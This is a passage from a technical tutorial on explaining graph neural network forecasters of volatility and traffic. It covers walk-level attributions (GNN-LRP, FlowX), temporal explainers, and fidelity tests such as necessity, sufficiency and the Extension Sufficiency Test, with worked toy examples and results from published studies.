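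An analyst can therefore use attention to suggest which source nodes to examine, then run a removal test on each. In *GraphToolbox*, attention and the removal test agreed only moderately on a second graph of the French regions, so an analyst should also test some sources with low attention. Campagne and colleagues propose checking the whole ranking by keeping only the edges with the most attention and measuring how much the forecast error changes.

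## Follow the influence through time and along paths

Suppose that the scores for bank A's volatility forecast rank bank C first and bank B second. This ranking does not establish that trouble at C spreads to A, because it doesn't show the direction of a channel, its delay or any nodes in between. The ranking covers only A's forecast, and A's data may matter just as much for C's forecast, as expected if a common shock moves both banks. C's score may combine data from yesterday with data from last month. C's data may have reached A's forecast along an edge between the two banks, or only through B.

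### Two models with identical node scores

Take a chain in which C has an edge to B and B has an edge to A, with no edge from C to A. In each of two linear layers, a node's new state is 0.4 times its own state plus 0.6 times the state of the node that sends to it. If the volatilities are $x_A = 1$, $x_B = 2$ and $x_C = 5$, the first layer gives

$$h_A = 0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 2 = 1.6, \qquad h_B = 0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 5 = 3.8$$

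and the second layer gives the forecast $\hat{y}_A = 0.4 \times 1.6 + 0.6 \times 3.8 = 2.92$. In terms of the original data, this is

$$\hat{y}_A = 0.16\,x_A + 0.48\,x_B + 0.36\,x_C$$

C never sends a message to A, yet its data contributes $0.36 \times 5 = 1.8$ to the forecast.

If we replace the edge from C to B with an edge from C to A of weight 0.45, C's data can travel to A in either the first layer or the second. Each route multiplies the data by $0.45 \times 0.4 = 0.18$. The total is again 0.36, so the formula for the forecast is unchanged. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values for the nodes' data are therefore the same for both models, and none of them can show whether C's data came through B.

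Cutting edges reveals whether B is an intermediary. Suppressing the messages from B to A lowers the forecast to 0.16 in the chain, but only to 1.96 in the model with the direct edge. Setting B's volatility to zero lowers the forecast to 1.96 in both models, because B still passes on C's data in the chain. The analyst therefore has to remove B's connections as well as its data.

### Scoring whole walks

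A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for each stage of the model, that traces a route from the input data to the forecast. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, introduced GNN-LRP, which scores every walk. It starts from the forecast and works backwards. At each layer, it divides a node's score among the nodes that supplied its state, in proportion to what each supplied. With one number per node, the rule is

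$$R_{J \to K \to \dots} = \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_J\, w}{\sum_{J'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{J'}\, w}\; R_{K \to \dots}$$

where $\lambda_{JK}$ is the weight of the edge from $J$ to $K$ and $w$ is a learned weight.

In the chain, 0.64 of the 2.92 forecast comes from A's state and 2.28 from B's. B's state of 3.8 is made up of 0.8 from B's own data and 3.0 from C's, so 0.48 of the 2.28 comes from B's data and 1.80 from C's. The table lists all the walks in both models. A repeated letter means the node kept its data for one layer.

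| Walk | Chain | Direct edge |
|---|---|---|
| A → A → A | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B → A → A | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| B → B → A | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| C → B → A | 1.80 | – |
| C → A → A | – | 0.90 |
| C → C → A | – | 0.90 |
| Total | 2.92 | 2.92 |

Adding up the scores of the walks that start at each node gives the same node scores as before, 0.16, 0.96 and 1.80. Walk scores can also reveal effects that cancel out in a node score. If C raised the forecast by 1.8 through B and lowered it by 1.8 through another bank, its node score would be zero.

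Schnake and colleagues prove that the scores add up to the output if the layers are piecewise linear and have no constant terms. Most trained forecasters have constant terms, so the scores may not account for the whole forecast. For real networks, they replace $w$ with $w + \gamma \max(0, w)$, which favours positive contributions and makes the scores less noisy. This has no effect in the toy model, where all the weights are positive, but elsewhere the scores depend partly on the choice of $\gamma$.

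GNN-LRP works with GraphSAGE with mean aggregation, the layer in Wade's stock models. Schnake and colleagues tested it by adding or removing nodes in the order each explanation implied and tracking the model's output. GNN-LRP did best in nearly every comparison, on artificial graphs, text, molecules and images. The molecular tests are the closest to forecasting because the output is a number. In those tests, its lead over GNNExplainer was small for a molecule's energy (10.47 against 10.41, where higher is better) and somewhat larger for its dipole moment (1.09 against 1.01). None of the tests used time series.

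*FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the need for such scores with the example of a planner who wants to relieve a jammed junction. Edge scores may show that two roads into the junction and two roads out of it all matter, but they don't show which way the traffic from each incoming road turns, so the planner can't use them to choose between different overpasses.

FlowX uses Shapley values to score walks, or "message flows" in its terminology. A single flow can't be removed from a model on its own, because the smallest removable part is an edge in one layer, which may carry several flows. In the chain, removing the edge from B to A in the second layer eliminates both B → B → A and C → B → A, and the forecast falls by 2.28. FlowX estimates each flow's share by sampling many such removals. It then trains the scores further so that the top flows are either necessary or sufficient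 for the prediction.

Gui and colleagues also object that GNN-LRP belongs to a family of methods whose explanations can stay the same when the model's weights are randomised. If that happens, the explanation mostly reflects the graph and the input data rather than anything the model learned. Anyone who applies GNN-LRP to a forecaster can test for this with little computation. FlowX avoids this objection, but its framework is for classifiers, so its value for numerical forecasts is still uncertain.

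### The number of walks

Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, count $M^{L+1}$ possible walks for $M$ nodes and $L$ layers, or $M^L$ for a single target. If each node has only $d$ neighbours, each target has $(d+1)^L$ walks, since a node can also keep its own data. Wade's three-layer models would have roughly $44^3$, or 85,000, walks per stock in the quiet week of 2018, and $434^3$, or 82 million, in the Covid crash. The basic form of GNN-LRP needs a separate pass through the model for each walk.

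*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents a faster search. At each layer, the algorithm keeps only the best continuation from each point, so the computation needed to find the top walk grows linearly with the number of layers instead of exponentially. The search is exact for walks between neurons (the individual numbers in each node's state) but approximate for walks between nodes, because a node-level score sums many neuron-level scores, and several weak ones can together outweigh the strongest. Xiong and colleagues found the error negligible in tests on epidemics, molecules and language.

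Even a perfect list of the top ten walks may explain very little of a forecast that has 82 million walks, so the list should come with the share of the forecast it explains. A total over many walks is often more useful, and GNN-LRP can compute one in a single pass by fixing the nodes of interest and summing over all possible nodes at the other positions in the walk. An analyst can use this to compare C's total contribution with the part that arrives through B.

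### Layers are not lags

The order of the nodes in a walk is the order of computation within one forecast, not an order in time. In the chain model, all three volatilities come from the same day, and C → B → A describes two steps of arithmetic. Suppose that a shock to C raises B's volatility on Tuesday and A's on Wednesday. By Tuesday evening, B's volatility already reflects the shock, so a forecast of A's volatility on Wednesday may need only B's data. The model then shows a direct link from B to A, although the shock began at C. The opposite error can occur if C affects A directly but the graph has no edge between them. The model can then use C's data only through B, so C → B → A gets a high score.

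To find the delay, the analyst needs a score for each dated input. Wade's volatility features make this difficult because their windows overlap and all include yesterday's volatility. *Graph Neural Networks for Forecasting Multivariate Realized Volatility with Spillover Effects* (Zhang, Pu and colleagues, 2023) uses separate windows for yesterday, the four days before that, and the 17 days before those. Scoring each window can at least separate yesterday's influence from last week's. Scores for finer lags are less reliable because successive days of a persistent series are nearly identical, and the model can use either.

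Two methods for regularly sampled series build the explanation into the forecaster, so neither can explain an already-trained model. *Explainable Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Tang, Xia and Huang, 2023) presents the first, STExplainer. It uses one graph of places and another of time steps, and learns which edges to keep in each while it learns to forecast. Its training objective rewards accuracy and penalises the information that the kept edges carry. For 307 sensors and 12 time steps, the two graphs together have at most about 94,000 entries, whereas a joint graph of every sensor at every step would have 13.6 million.

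This saving makes spillovers harder to trace, because the spatial graph condenses each sensor's whole history into one vector and the temporal graph condenses all the sensors at each step. The explanation can therefore show that sensor C matters and that readings from 20 minutes ago matter, but not that sensor C's reading from 20 minutes ago matters. The temporal graph also starts with edges in both directions between all pairs of steps, so its edges can run from later steps to earlier ones.

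Tang and colleagues tested STExplainer on three Californian traffic datasets and on crime in New York and Chicago. On PEMS04, its mean absolute error was 18.57, compared with 19.21 for the best earlier model tested. This doesn't show that the edges matter, because STID, which passes no messages, reached 18.35 in the study by Martin and colleagues, though perhaps under different conditions. Removing the subgraphs STExplainer selected changed its forecasts more than removing those chosen by GNNExplainer, PGExplainer or GraphMask, but Tang and colleagues had no known connections to check the subgraphs against. In the examples, linked districts of Chicago had similar amenities, and linked sensors had peaks and troughs at similar times, which a common shock would also produce.

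*GINTRIP* (Royat, Moghadas and colleagues, 2024) selects a new set of nodes for each input window and replaces part of the other nodes' information with noise. It also compares the selected subgraph with prototypes, which are learned examples of congested and uncongested traffic. Changes in the selection from hour to hour are easier to follow than in STExplainer's separate graphs, but the selection still does not show when the influence occurred within a window. On PEMS04, Royat and colleagues report an error of 18.62 for GINTRIP and 19.09 for STExplainer. The error reported in STExplainer's own paper is 18.57, which would make STExplainer the more accurate model, and GINTRIP was slightly less accurate on the other two traffic datasets. GINTRIP does better on how far the forecast depends on the selected nodes, but this was again measured without known connections.

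Shapley values can instead attribute an existing forecaster's predictions to particular places and times. In *Discovering the Precursors of Traffic Breakdowns Using Spatiotemporal Graph Attribution Networks*, Mo, Liao and colleagues (2025) did this for a model of Interstate 24 in Tennessee with 684 nodes. They found that the most influential neighbours were not always the closest, and that the lane beside a merging area was a major source of congestion. The finding about the merging area is plausible, but the data covered only the four main lanes. The lane beside the merge may score highly because traffic from the ramp first appears in the data there.

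The timing is also less precise than it looks, because the sensors reported only every 30 seconds and a smoothing method filled in values for every 10 seconds and every tenth of a mile. Very short delays may therefore come from the smoothing. The paper names abrupt braking as another major cause, but the model's inputs were flow, density and speed, and the explanations presented show only where the influence came from.

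### Networks of events

Some temporal graphs consist of events rather than regular readings. Each event, such as a user editing a Wikipedia page, has two nodes, a time and some features. An explainer for these graphs can estimate what would happen without one event. A stock's volatility has a value every day, so there is no equivalent event to delete, and results for event graphs do not automatically apply to volatility data.

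In *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, Sussek and Heindorf (2026) give each past event a signed Shapley value. They then use Owen values, which extend Shapley values to grouped inputs, to divide it among the event's features, its timing and the node where it started. The parts always add up to the event's Shapley value.

That property would also help with regularly sampled series, where each source node would be a group and its lags the members. In the earlier example, separate Shapley values favoured bank A because it had two features and bank B had one. Owen values give each of A's features 0.15 and B's feature 0.3, so both banks correctly total 0.3.

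Sussek and Heindorf tested the method on predictions of new links in data from Wikipedia, Reddit and an online course, where it ranked ahead of two earlier explainers on average. Their most instructive result came from an artificial task in which the model, TGAT, had to predict the current time from events that were always one step apart. It received only the gaps between events, so the task should have been impossible, but its predictions were accurate.

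The explainer gave a high score to an event between nodes H and B, and traced most of that score to H's features, which were all zero. H had no earlier events, so the software had filled the space with placeholders dated at time zero. These placeholders therefore received all the attention, and the gap since time zero revealed the answer. A ranked list of events would have shown only that H influenced B. Scoring the events took about 1.8 seconds per explanation, but dividing up a single event's score took about 50 seconds, and the number of events grows exponentially with the number of hops.

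*GRExplainer* (Li, Wang and Yan, 2025) covers both event graphs and snapshot graphs, which record the whole network at successive times. It orders the nodes and trains a recurrent network to generate a connected subgraph. On six datasets and three models, it beat earlier explainers, and on the online course data it was 16 times faster than the fastest of them. The reported 35,440% improvement in fidelity on the same data is hard to interpret, since a percentage that large usually means the competing score was close to zero. GRExplainer explains predictions of whether a link will appear, so it would need a different objective to explain forecasts of volatility or demand.

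### Second-hop neighbours in volatility forecasts

Walk scores are only worth following if distant nodes improve the forecast. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 27 large US stocks, with forecasts from July 2011 to June 2021. The table shows next-day errors relative to those of a linear model that uses only each stock's own past and was trained on squared error. All the models in the table were trained on QLIKE, a loss that penalises forecasts more for being too low than for being too high.

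| Model | Squared error | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Own past, linear | 0.927 | 0.981 |
| Own past and direct neighbours, linear | 0.886 | 0.983 |
| One graph layer, nonlinear | 0.867 | 0.961 |
| Two graph layers, nonlinear | 0.879 | 0.959 |
| Three graph layers, nonlinear | 0.894 | 0.963 |

Making the neighbours' effect nonlinear lowered both QLIKE and squared error, but adding a second layer made no clear difference ($p = 0.40$). With training on squared error, a second layer again made no clear difference ($p = 0.75$), and a third raised the squared error to 1.210. At one week, the nonlinear effect lowered QLIKE (0.936 to 0.913) but not squared error (0.842 to 0.855), and at one month it lowered neither.

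These graph layers have no self-connections, so a node cannot keep its data for a layer, and the second layer replaces the direct neighbours' term instead of adding to it. In the toy chain, such a two-layer model would include C → B → A but lose both of B's walks. In a dense graph, many direct neighbours still reach the node by a two-step route. Even so, comparing one layer with two does not quite test the effect of adding second-hop neighbours.

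A linear model in the same study is a cleaner test because it gives second-hop neighbours a separate term. It was not significantly better either ($p = 0.35$), and the coefficient on second-hop neighbours' previous-day volatility was about one-eighth of that for direct neighbours.

Second-hop neighbours can add little in this graph. It directly connects 58% of stock pairs, and another 42% are two steps apart, so the second hop reaches nearly all the remaining stocks. Zhang and colleagues also left out edges between stocks whose returns are unrelated once the other stocks are known. In a larger set of stocks from the S&P 100, only 24% of pairs have a direct edge, so distant nodes have more room to improve the forecast. Even there, models with one and two layers had the same next-day QLIKE error, 0.969.

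These results weaken claims of indirect spillovers that rest on a deep model's walk scores. If C's past does not improve the forecast once B's past is in the model, a high score for C → B → A describes only how the model computes its forecast. But the lack of a gain does not rule out an indirect channel. In the example of Tuesday and Wednesday, the shock passes from C through B to A, and C's past adds nothing because B's volatility already reflects the shock.

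## Test whether the explanation is true of the model

A subgraph, a set of scores and a list of walks are all claims about how a trained model reached its forecast. The analyst can check these claims by running the model again on altered inputs. This tests only whether the explanation is faithful to the model. If the model has learned a coincidence, a faithful explanation will describe that coincidence.

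### Necessity and sufficiency

An explanation is necessary to the extent that the forecast changes when the analyst removes it. It is sufficient to the extent that the forecast stays the same when the analyst removes everything else. Fidelity measures put numbers on these two properties. For classifiers, *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the standard measure of necessity as the average fall in the probability of the predicted class:

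$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\big)$$

Here $f(G_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability the model gives with the full graph, and $G_i^{1-m_i}$ is the same graph without the explanation. Fidelity⁻ makes the same comparison with a graph containing only the explanation, so a low value is better.

When the probability of the predicted class falls, the missing part must have supported the prediction. A forecast has no such preferred direction. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that measures of this kind extend to regression only once someone specifies which changes count in the explanation's favour. The simplest choice is to count changes in both directions. If $\hat{y}_{\setminus S}$ is the forecast after removing the neighbours in $S$, and $\hat{y}_S$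 is the forecast with only those neighbours, then

$$\mathrm{Nec}(S) = |\hat{y} - \hat{y}_{\setminus S}|, \qquad \mathrm{Suf}(S) = |\hat{y} - \hat{y}_S|$$

A good explanation has a large necessity gap and a small sufficiency gap. An analyst who wants to know why a forecast is unusually high should keep the sign of the change, as the leave-one-out score does.

The survey also combines its two measures into one score, the harmonic mean of Fidelity⁺ and 1 − Fidelity⁻. This score makes sense for probabilities but not for a volatility forecast that moved by 1.4 percentage points. It is simpler to report both measures in the units of the forecast, next to the model's typical error.

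The two gaps can rank explanations differently. In the toy model, where the neighbours' volatilities are 2, 2 and 5, keeping only nodes 2 and 4 changes the forecast by 0.3, and removing them changes it by 0.6. Keeping only nodes 2 and 3 changes it by 0.6, and removing them changes it by 1.2. Nodes 2 and 4 are therefore more sufficient but less necessary than nodes 2 and 3.

An explanation can be sufficient without being necessary at all. Suppose the neighbours' volatilities are 3, 1 and 5, which leaves their average at 3 and the forecast at 2.2. Keeping only node 2, whose value is 3, gives 2.2. Removing only node 2 also gives 2.2, because the average of 1 and 5 is 3. A search for the smallest subgraph that reproduces the forecast would return node 2, although the model gives all three neighbours the same weight.

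*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for classifiers. Its example is a model that checks only whether a graph has any edge. One edge is enough to reproduce a positive answer, but removing that edge from a graph with several doesn't change the answer. The paper also shows that, under idealised assumptions, several popular methods for training models to explain themselves reward exactly this kind of minimal subgraph.

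### Five tests, in order

A fidelity number means little without something to compare it with. The easiest tests come first below, and an explanation that fails any of the first three is rarely worth testing further.

1. Measure how far the forecast moves when the explanation is absent.
2. Compare that movement with the effect of removing random subgraphs of the same size.
3. Run the explainer again on the same model, with different starting values.
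4. Retrain the model from other seeds and explain each version.
5. Replace the trained weights with random ones and explain the resulting model.

The first test checks whether the neighbours matter enough to rank. In the persistent toy model, which gives the neighbours only 5% of the weight, removing all three neighbours changes the forecast by 0.15. If forecasts from different training seeds vary by more than that, the ranking is not worth publishing.

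For the second test, the analyst draws $B$ random sets $S_b$ and counts how many do at least as well as the explanation:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \mathrm{Nec}(S_b) \geq \mathrm{Nec}(S)\}}{1 + B}$$

The random sets should come from edges that can reach the target, with the same number at each distance as in the explanation. Otherwise most sets will consist of distant edges that have little effect, and any explanation made of direct neighbours will look good. Necessity is a harder test than sufficiency here because GNNExplainer searches for a small sufficiency gap, so beating random subgraphs on sufficiency mostly shows that the search worked.

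Some published explanations fail this comparison. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) compared these models' explanations with a completely uninformed baseline and concluded that it is hard to call the models faithful by design. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) later summarized that work in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, writing that the classifiers seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

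Even a fair comparison can fail to detect padding, meaning irrelevant edges added to an explanation. In the one-layer toy model, an explanation consisting of only the edge from node 4 to node 1 has a necessity gap of 0.6. The gap stays at 0.6 after adding the edge from node 5 to node 4, which is out of the model's reach. Azzolin and colleagues prove that common necessity measures ignore irrelevant edges in this way. They instead delete a fixed number of the explanation's edges at random. Deleting one edge gives a gap of 0.6 for the short explanation and an average of 0.3 for the padded one. When they enlarged explanations on an artificial dataset from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, a common measure hardly changed (from 18 to 21 out of 100), while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

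Disagreement means different things in the third and fourth tests. If the explainer gives different answers for the same model, either it is unreliable or several explanations are equally good, like {2, 4} and {3, 4} in the original toy model. If the answers differ between retrained models, each may be true of its own model, because training can produce different rules that give the same forecasts, as in the earlier example of two banks with identical volatility.

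In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained three types of GNN on the simple task of recognising how a random graph had been generated, using node features such as the number of connections. The models classified perfectly, yet the importance that GNNExplainer gave each feature varied substantially with the type of model, its settings and the random seed. An analyst who found the same in a volatility model could still use the feature ranking to describe one trained model, but should not present it as a finding about the banks.

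The fifth test checks whether the explanation depends on anything the model learned. With a neighbour weight of $w$ instead of 0.6, the leave-one-out scores for nodes 2, 3 and 4 in the original toy model are $-0.5w$, $-0.5w$ and $1.0w$. Node 4 has the largest absolute score for any nonzero $w$, so the ranking, though correct, comes from the graph and the day's data rather than from training. A real forecasting model has many features, and its weights determine which of them matter, so the ranking should change when the weights do.

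For some models, no useful explanation can be perfectly faithful. Azzolin and colleagues consider injective GNNs, in which different neighbourhoods always lead to different states. For these models, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's prediction is everything within reach of the GNN's layers. That set is uninformative because it is the same whatever weights the model learns. Useful explanations have to be smaller and only approximately faithful.

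### Two ways to remove an edge

These tests require removing edges, and the result depends on how the software removes them. In the earlier leave-one-out calculation for the toy model, structural deletion of node 2's edge raises the forecast from 2.2 to 2.5, while message suppression lowers it to 1.8.

The choice can also decide whether an explanation beats the random baseline. The table shows the gaps for every pair of neighbours.

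| Pair | Necessity, deletion | Sufficiency, deletion | Necessity, suppression | Sufficiency, suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 4} or {3, 4} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| {2, 3} | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Average of the three pairs | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Nodes 2 and 4 are less necessary than the average pair under structural deletion, but better than average on both measures under message suppression. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses both methods. It rescales the remaining neighbours' weights after a removal in one test, but not in another, where the contributions add up.

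Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) show in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that the two methods always agree if every layer meets two conditions. First, adding a message of zero must not change the pooled result, which holds for a sum but not for a mean. Second, the weight on each remaining message must not depend on which other edges exist, which rules out attention and the scaling in graph convolutional networks (GCNs). These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since two violations can cancel out in contrived cases.

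They illustrated this with untrained models on a small graph, trying every possible set of removed edges. GIN, in the first row, is a GNN in which each node sums its neighbours' messages without weighting them.

| Layer | Zero messages have no effect | Weights ignore other edges | Largest gap between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | No | Yes | 0.410 |
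| GCN | Yes | No | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | Yes | No | 0.715 |

Wade's stock models use GraphSAGE with mean aggregation, so a fidelity score for them would have to specify the method.

The explainer makes the same choice when it builds a ranking, and Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether the two choices interact. They used integrated gradients to build one ranking of edges for each method of removal, then scored each ranking with both methods. The score $F$ is the area under a curve that tracks how far the output falls as the top-ranked edges disappear, up to half of them. With $S$ for structural deletion and $M$ for message suppression, and the first letter showing how they built the ranking and the second how they tested it, the interaction is

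$$D = (F_{SS} - F_{MS}) + (F_{MM} - F_{SM})$$

A positive $D$ means that rankings do better, on balance, when the test matches the way they were built. The experiments used models trained from ten seeds at each of four depths. For GIN, the two methods agreed to within rounding error on all nine datasets, as the theory predicts. For GCN and GATv2, $D$ was clearly positive in 10 of the 11 combinations of dataset and model that could be assessed. In nine of them, each ranking scored higher under its own method.

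They also took rankings from GNNExplainer and scored each one under both message suppression and edge deletion. The scores differed in seven of the 11 combinations, and were higher under suppression in five and under deletion in two. PyTorch Geometric's version of GNNExplainer uses a form of message suppression, because it weakens messages after the model has computed its weights. An analyst who checks its output by deleting edges from the graph is therefore testing something different from what the explainer optimised.

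GNNExplainer also did poorly on the third test in the list above. Repeated runs on the same graph often produced weakly correlated rankings. In a pilot, the rankings had not reliably settled even after 1,600 steps, 16 times the default. All these experiments involved classifying whole graphs, so we don't know how large the disagreement is for forecasts. The conditions for agreement, however, also apply to numerical outputs.

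Di Mauro and colleagues treat neither structural deletion nor message suppression as correct. Structural deletion shows what the model would forecast if two stocks had no link. Message suppression shows how much the forecast uses the message passed along the edge, but in the toy model it amounts to using a baseline of zero. For questions about a shock to one source, the typical-value baseline recommended earlier seems better than either method.

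### Stable rankings that do no better than chance

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of explainers. It compares eight explainers on ten tasks, using about two million explanations. The tasks involve classification or regression on nodes or edges.

Two of their measures correspond to tests in the list above. Stability compares two explanations of the same prediction by the same explainer. It equals $1 - \lVert \hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2 \rVert / 2$, where $\hat{s}_1$ and $\hat{s}_2$ are the two vectors of edge scores, each rescaled to length 1. Pertinence compares the explainer's ranking with random orderings. It removes edges one at a time, from the highest score down, and records the share of steps at which the output is lower than after the same number of random removals. A random ordering should score about 0.5. The table shows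 the results for edges in the regression tasks.

| Explainer | Pertinence, node regression | Pertinence, edge regression | Stability (node, edge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.48 ± 0.12 | 0.60 ± 0.22 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| GraphMask | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.19 | 0.88, 0.89 |
| Gradient | 0.57 ± 0.20 | 0.59 ± 0.29 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Input × gradient | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.05 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 1.00, 1.00 |

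GNNExplainer was highly stable, but its edge ranking for node regression was no better than random. The ranking did little better in classification, scoring 0.54 for both nodes and edges. GNNExplainer's feature scores were more useful, with a pertinence of 0.67 for node regression and 0.90 for node classification. Nerini and colleagues recommend multiplying each input by its gradient as the default method. This did about as well as integrated gradients and took a small fraction of the time.

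The near-perfect scores should be read with caution because pertinence counts a removal as a success only if it lowers the output. GNNExplainer's masks are unsigned, so they can correctly include edges that lower the forecast, such as the one from node 2 in the original toy model, but deleting such an edge counts as a failure. Multiplying the input by the gradient gives signed scores, so the edges that raise the output rank first. Nerini and colleagues attribute the strength of gradient methods to their direct access to the model's weights, but the signed scores may explain part of the gap. A version of pertinence that counts changes in either direction would be fairer to masks. Ties also count as failures, so a score slightly below 0.5 doesn't mean a ranking is worse than random.

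The high stability of GNNExplainer seems to contradict the unstable rankings that Di Mauro and colleagues found. The tasks may explain some of the difference, but the measures differ too. Suppose one run gives two edges mask values of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The runs rank the edges in opposite orders, but their stability is 0.98. A spillover study usually names the top few sources, so agreement between rankings is the more relevant check.

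The regression data came from film ratings and an artificial dataset. Neither has the persistence or the strong common movements of volatility. These scores are therefore a reason to run the tests on a forecaster, but they don't show what the results will be.

### Keeping the altered graphs realistic

Fidelity measures have the same problem with distribution shift as the masks discussed earlier. Researchers have tried adapting the model to the altered graphs and making smaller alterations.

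*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) fine-tunes the model on graphs that lack the edges an explainer selected, then measures how informative those edges were. A second score checks whether the explainer put the edges in the right order. A forecaster with a single network could fine-tune the model in the same way by removing the selected edges on every training date.

However, a retrained model may rely on different inputs from the original. In the example of two banks with identical volatility, a model that relied only on bank 2 can switch to bank 3 during fine-tuning, which makes bank 2 appear uninformative. The result is therefore evidence about predictive dependence rather than about what the original model did. The fine-tuned model can also learn from the pattern of missing edges. If an explainer selects a bank only on days when that bank is volatile, the model can learn that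 a missing edge means high volatility.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) instead keeps the model fixed and makes smaller changes to the graph. To measure necessity, it deletes random subsets of the explanation's edges and averages the change in the output. To measure sufficiency, it does the same with the edges outside the explanation. Most of the graph stays in place, so the model's input is closer to its training data.

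Averaging can reverse a comparison even without distribution shift. In the original toy model, complete removal gave a gap of 0.6 for nodes 2 and 4 and 1.2 for nodes 2 and 3. If each edge in the explanation instead has a 30% chance of structural deletion, the average change is slightly larger for nodes 2 and 4 (0.243) than for nodes 2 and 3 (0.234). This happens because one edge usually disappears without the other, and node 4 matters most when it disappears alone. Since the result depends on the deletion probability, the analyst should try several values.

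*F-Fidelity* (2024) adds fine-tuning to this approach. Its tests include time series as well as images and text, so it is the most directly relevant to forecasting, although a single series has no edges to remove.

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) train new models to concentrate on the nodes an explainer selected, then test them on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. An explainer scores well if its selections improve accuracy on those graphs. A forecaster could try this by training on calm years and testing on a crisis. Better accuracy in the crisis would suggest that the selected nodes have a stable relationship with the target, but it would not show that the original model relied on them.

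### High scores for explanations that explain nothing

Explanations can be unfaithful even in models that select a subgraph and then predict from that selection alone, a design that appears to guarantee faithfulness. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen.

In the simplest example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The first part of the model can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node if not. The second part needs only the colour of the selected node to give the right answer. The predictions are perfect, but the explanation consists of a node that appears in every graph and is irrelevant to the task.

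Azzolin and colleagues trained three types of model on four datasets to produce unfaithful explanations in this way. Accuracy was mostly close to that of ordinary training. The researchers then recorded the percentage of these explanations that each fidelity measure rejected. Higher percentages are better because the explanations were known to be unfaithful. The table gives the range across the three types of model.

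| Dataset | Remove the explanation | Remove the rest | Delete random edges from the rest | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 15–27% | 12–32% | 0–11% | 48–49% |
| Images of digits | 38–58% | 65–93% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 4–5% | 21–70% | 70–75% | 94–97% |
| Sentences | 9–44% | 8–51% | 4–14% | 49–62% |

The last column is their own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test. It keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the rest of the graph, and takes the largest change in the output. For a forecast, with $N$ as the full set of neighbours, it becomes

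$$\mathrm{EST}(S) = \max_{S \subseteq T \subseteq N} |\hat{y} - \hat{y}_T|$$

This detects the problem in the earlier example, where the neighbours' volatilities were 3, 1 and 5. Node 2 alone has a sufficiency gap of zero, but adding node 4 raises the forecast to 2.8 and adding node 3 lowers it to 1.6, so the EST is 0.6. The measure is deliberately strict and can reject a faithful explanation because one of the many graphs tested is unrealistic. It also does not detect padding. With many neighbours, the analyst can test only a sample of sets, as Azzolin and colleagues did with 50 per explanation.

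The problem can also occur without deception. After ordinary training, one model classified images of digits with 87% accuracy, but its explanations highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of those explanations. Other models trained the same way gave sensible explanations, so the outcome depends on the model and the data.

STExplainer and GINTRIP, the traffic forecasters described earlier, also learn which connections or nodes to select while they learn to forecast. Azzolin and colleagues studied classification and did not test these models, but the same problem could arise in them and is worth checking for. Selections with adjustable weights could contain even more hidden information, because the weight on a node whose data never changes could encode the forecast itself. The published comparisons for both models measure how far the forecast depends on the selected parts, and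 a selection that encoded the forecast would score well on that measure. EST would be a useful additional test, but it would need a tolerance for small changes because a numerical forecast nearly always moves a little.

### Choose the test to fit the claim

No single measure can settle whether an explanation is faithful. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three well-known criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them are necessity and sufficiency. The third, infidelity, checks whether a list of scores $\phi$ predicts how the output responds to random changes $I$ in the input:

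$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [\hat{y}(x) - \hat{y}(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

In the toy model, the gradients predict every such response exactly, so their infidelity is zero. But they are the same for every neighbour, so they cannot show which neighbour made today's forecast high. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" leaves several choices open, including which comparisons to make and how to combine them, and that the explanation's purpose must justify these choices. A claim that bank C raised the forecast needs a signed removal test, a claim that five banks account for the forecast needs sufficiency and EST, and a claim about how the forecast would respond to slightly higher volatility needs infidelity.

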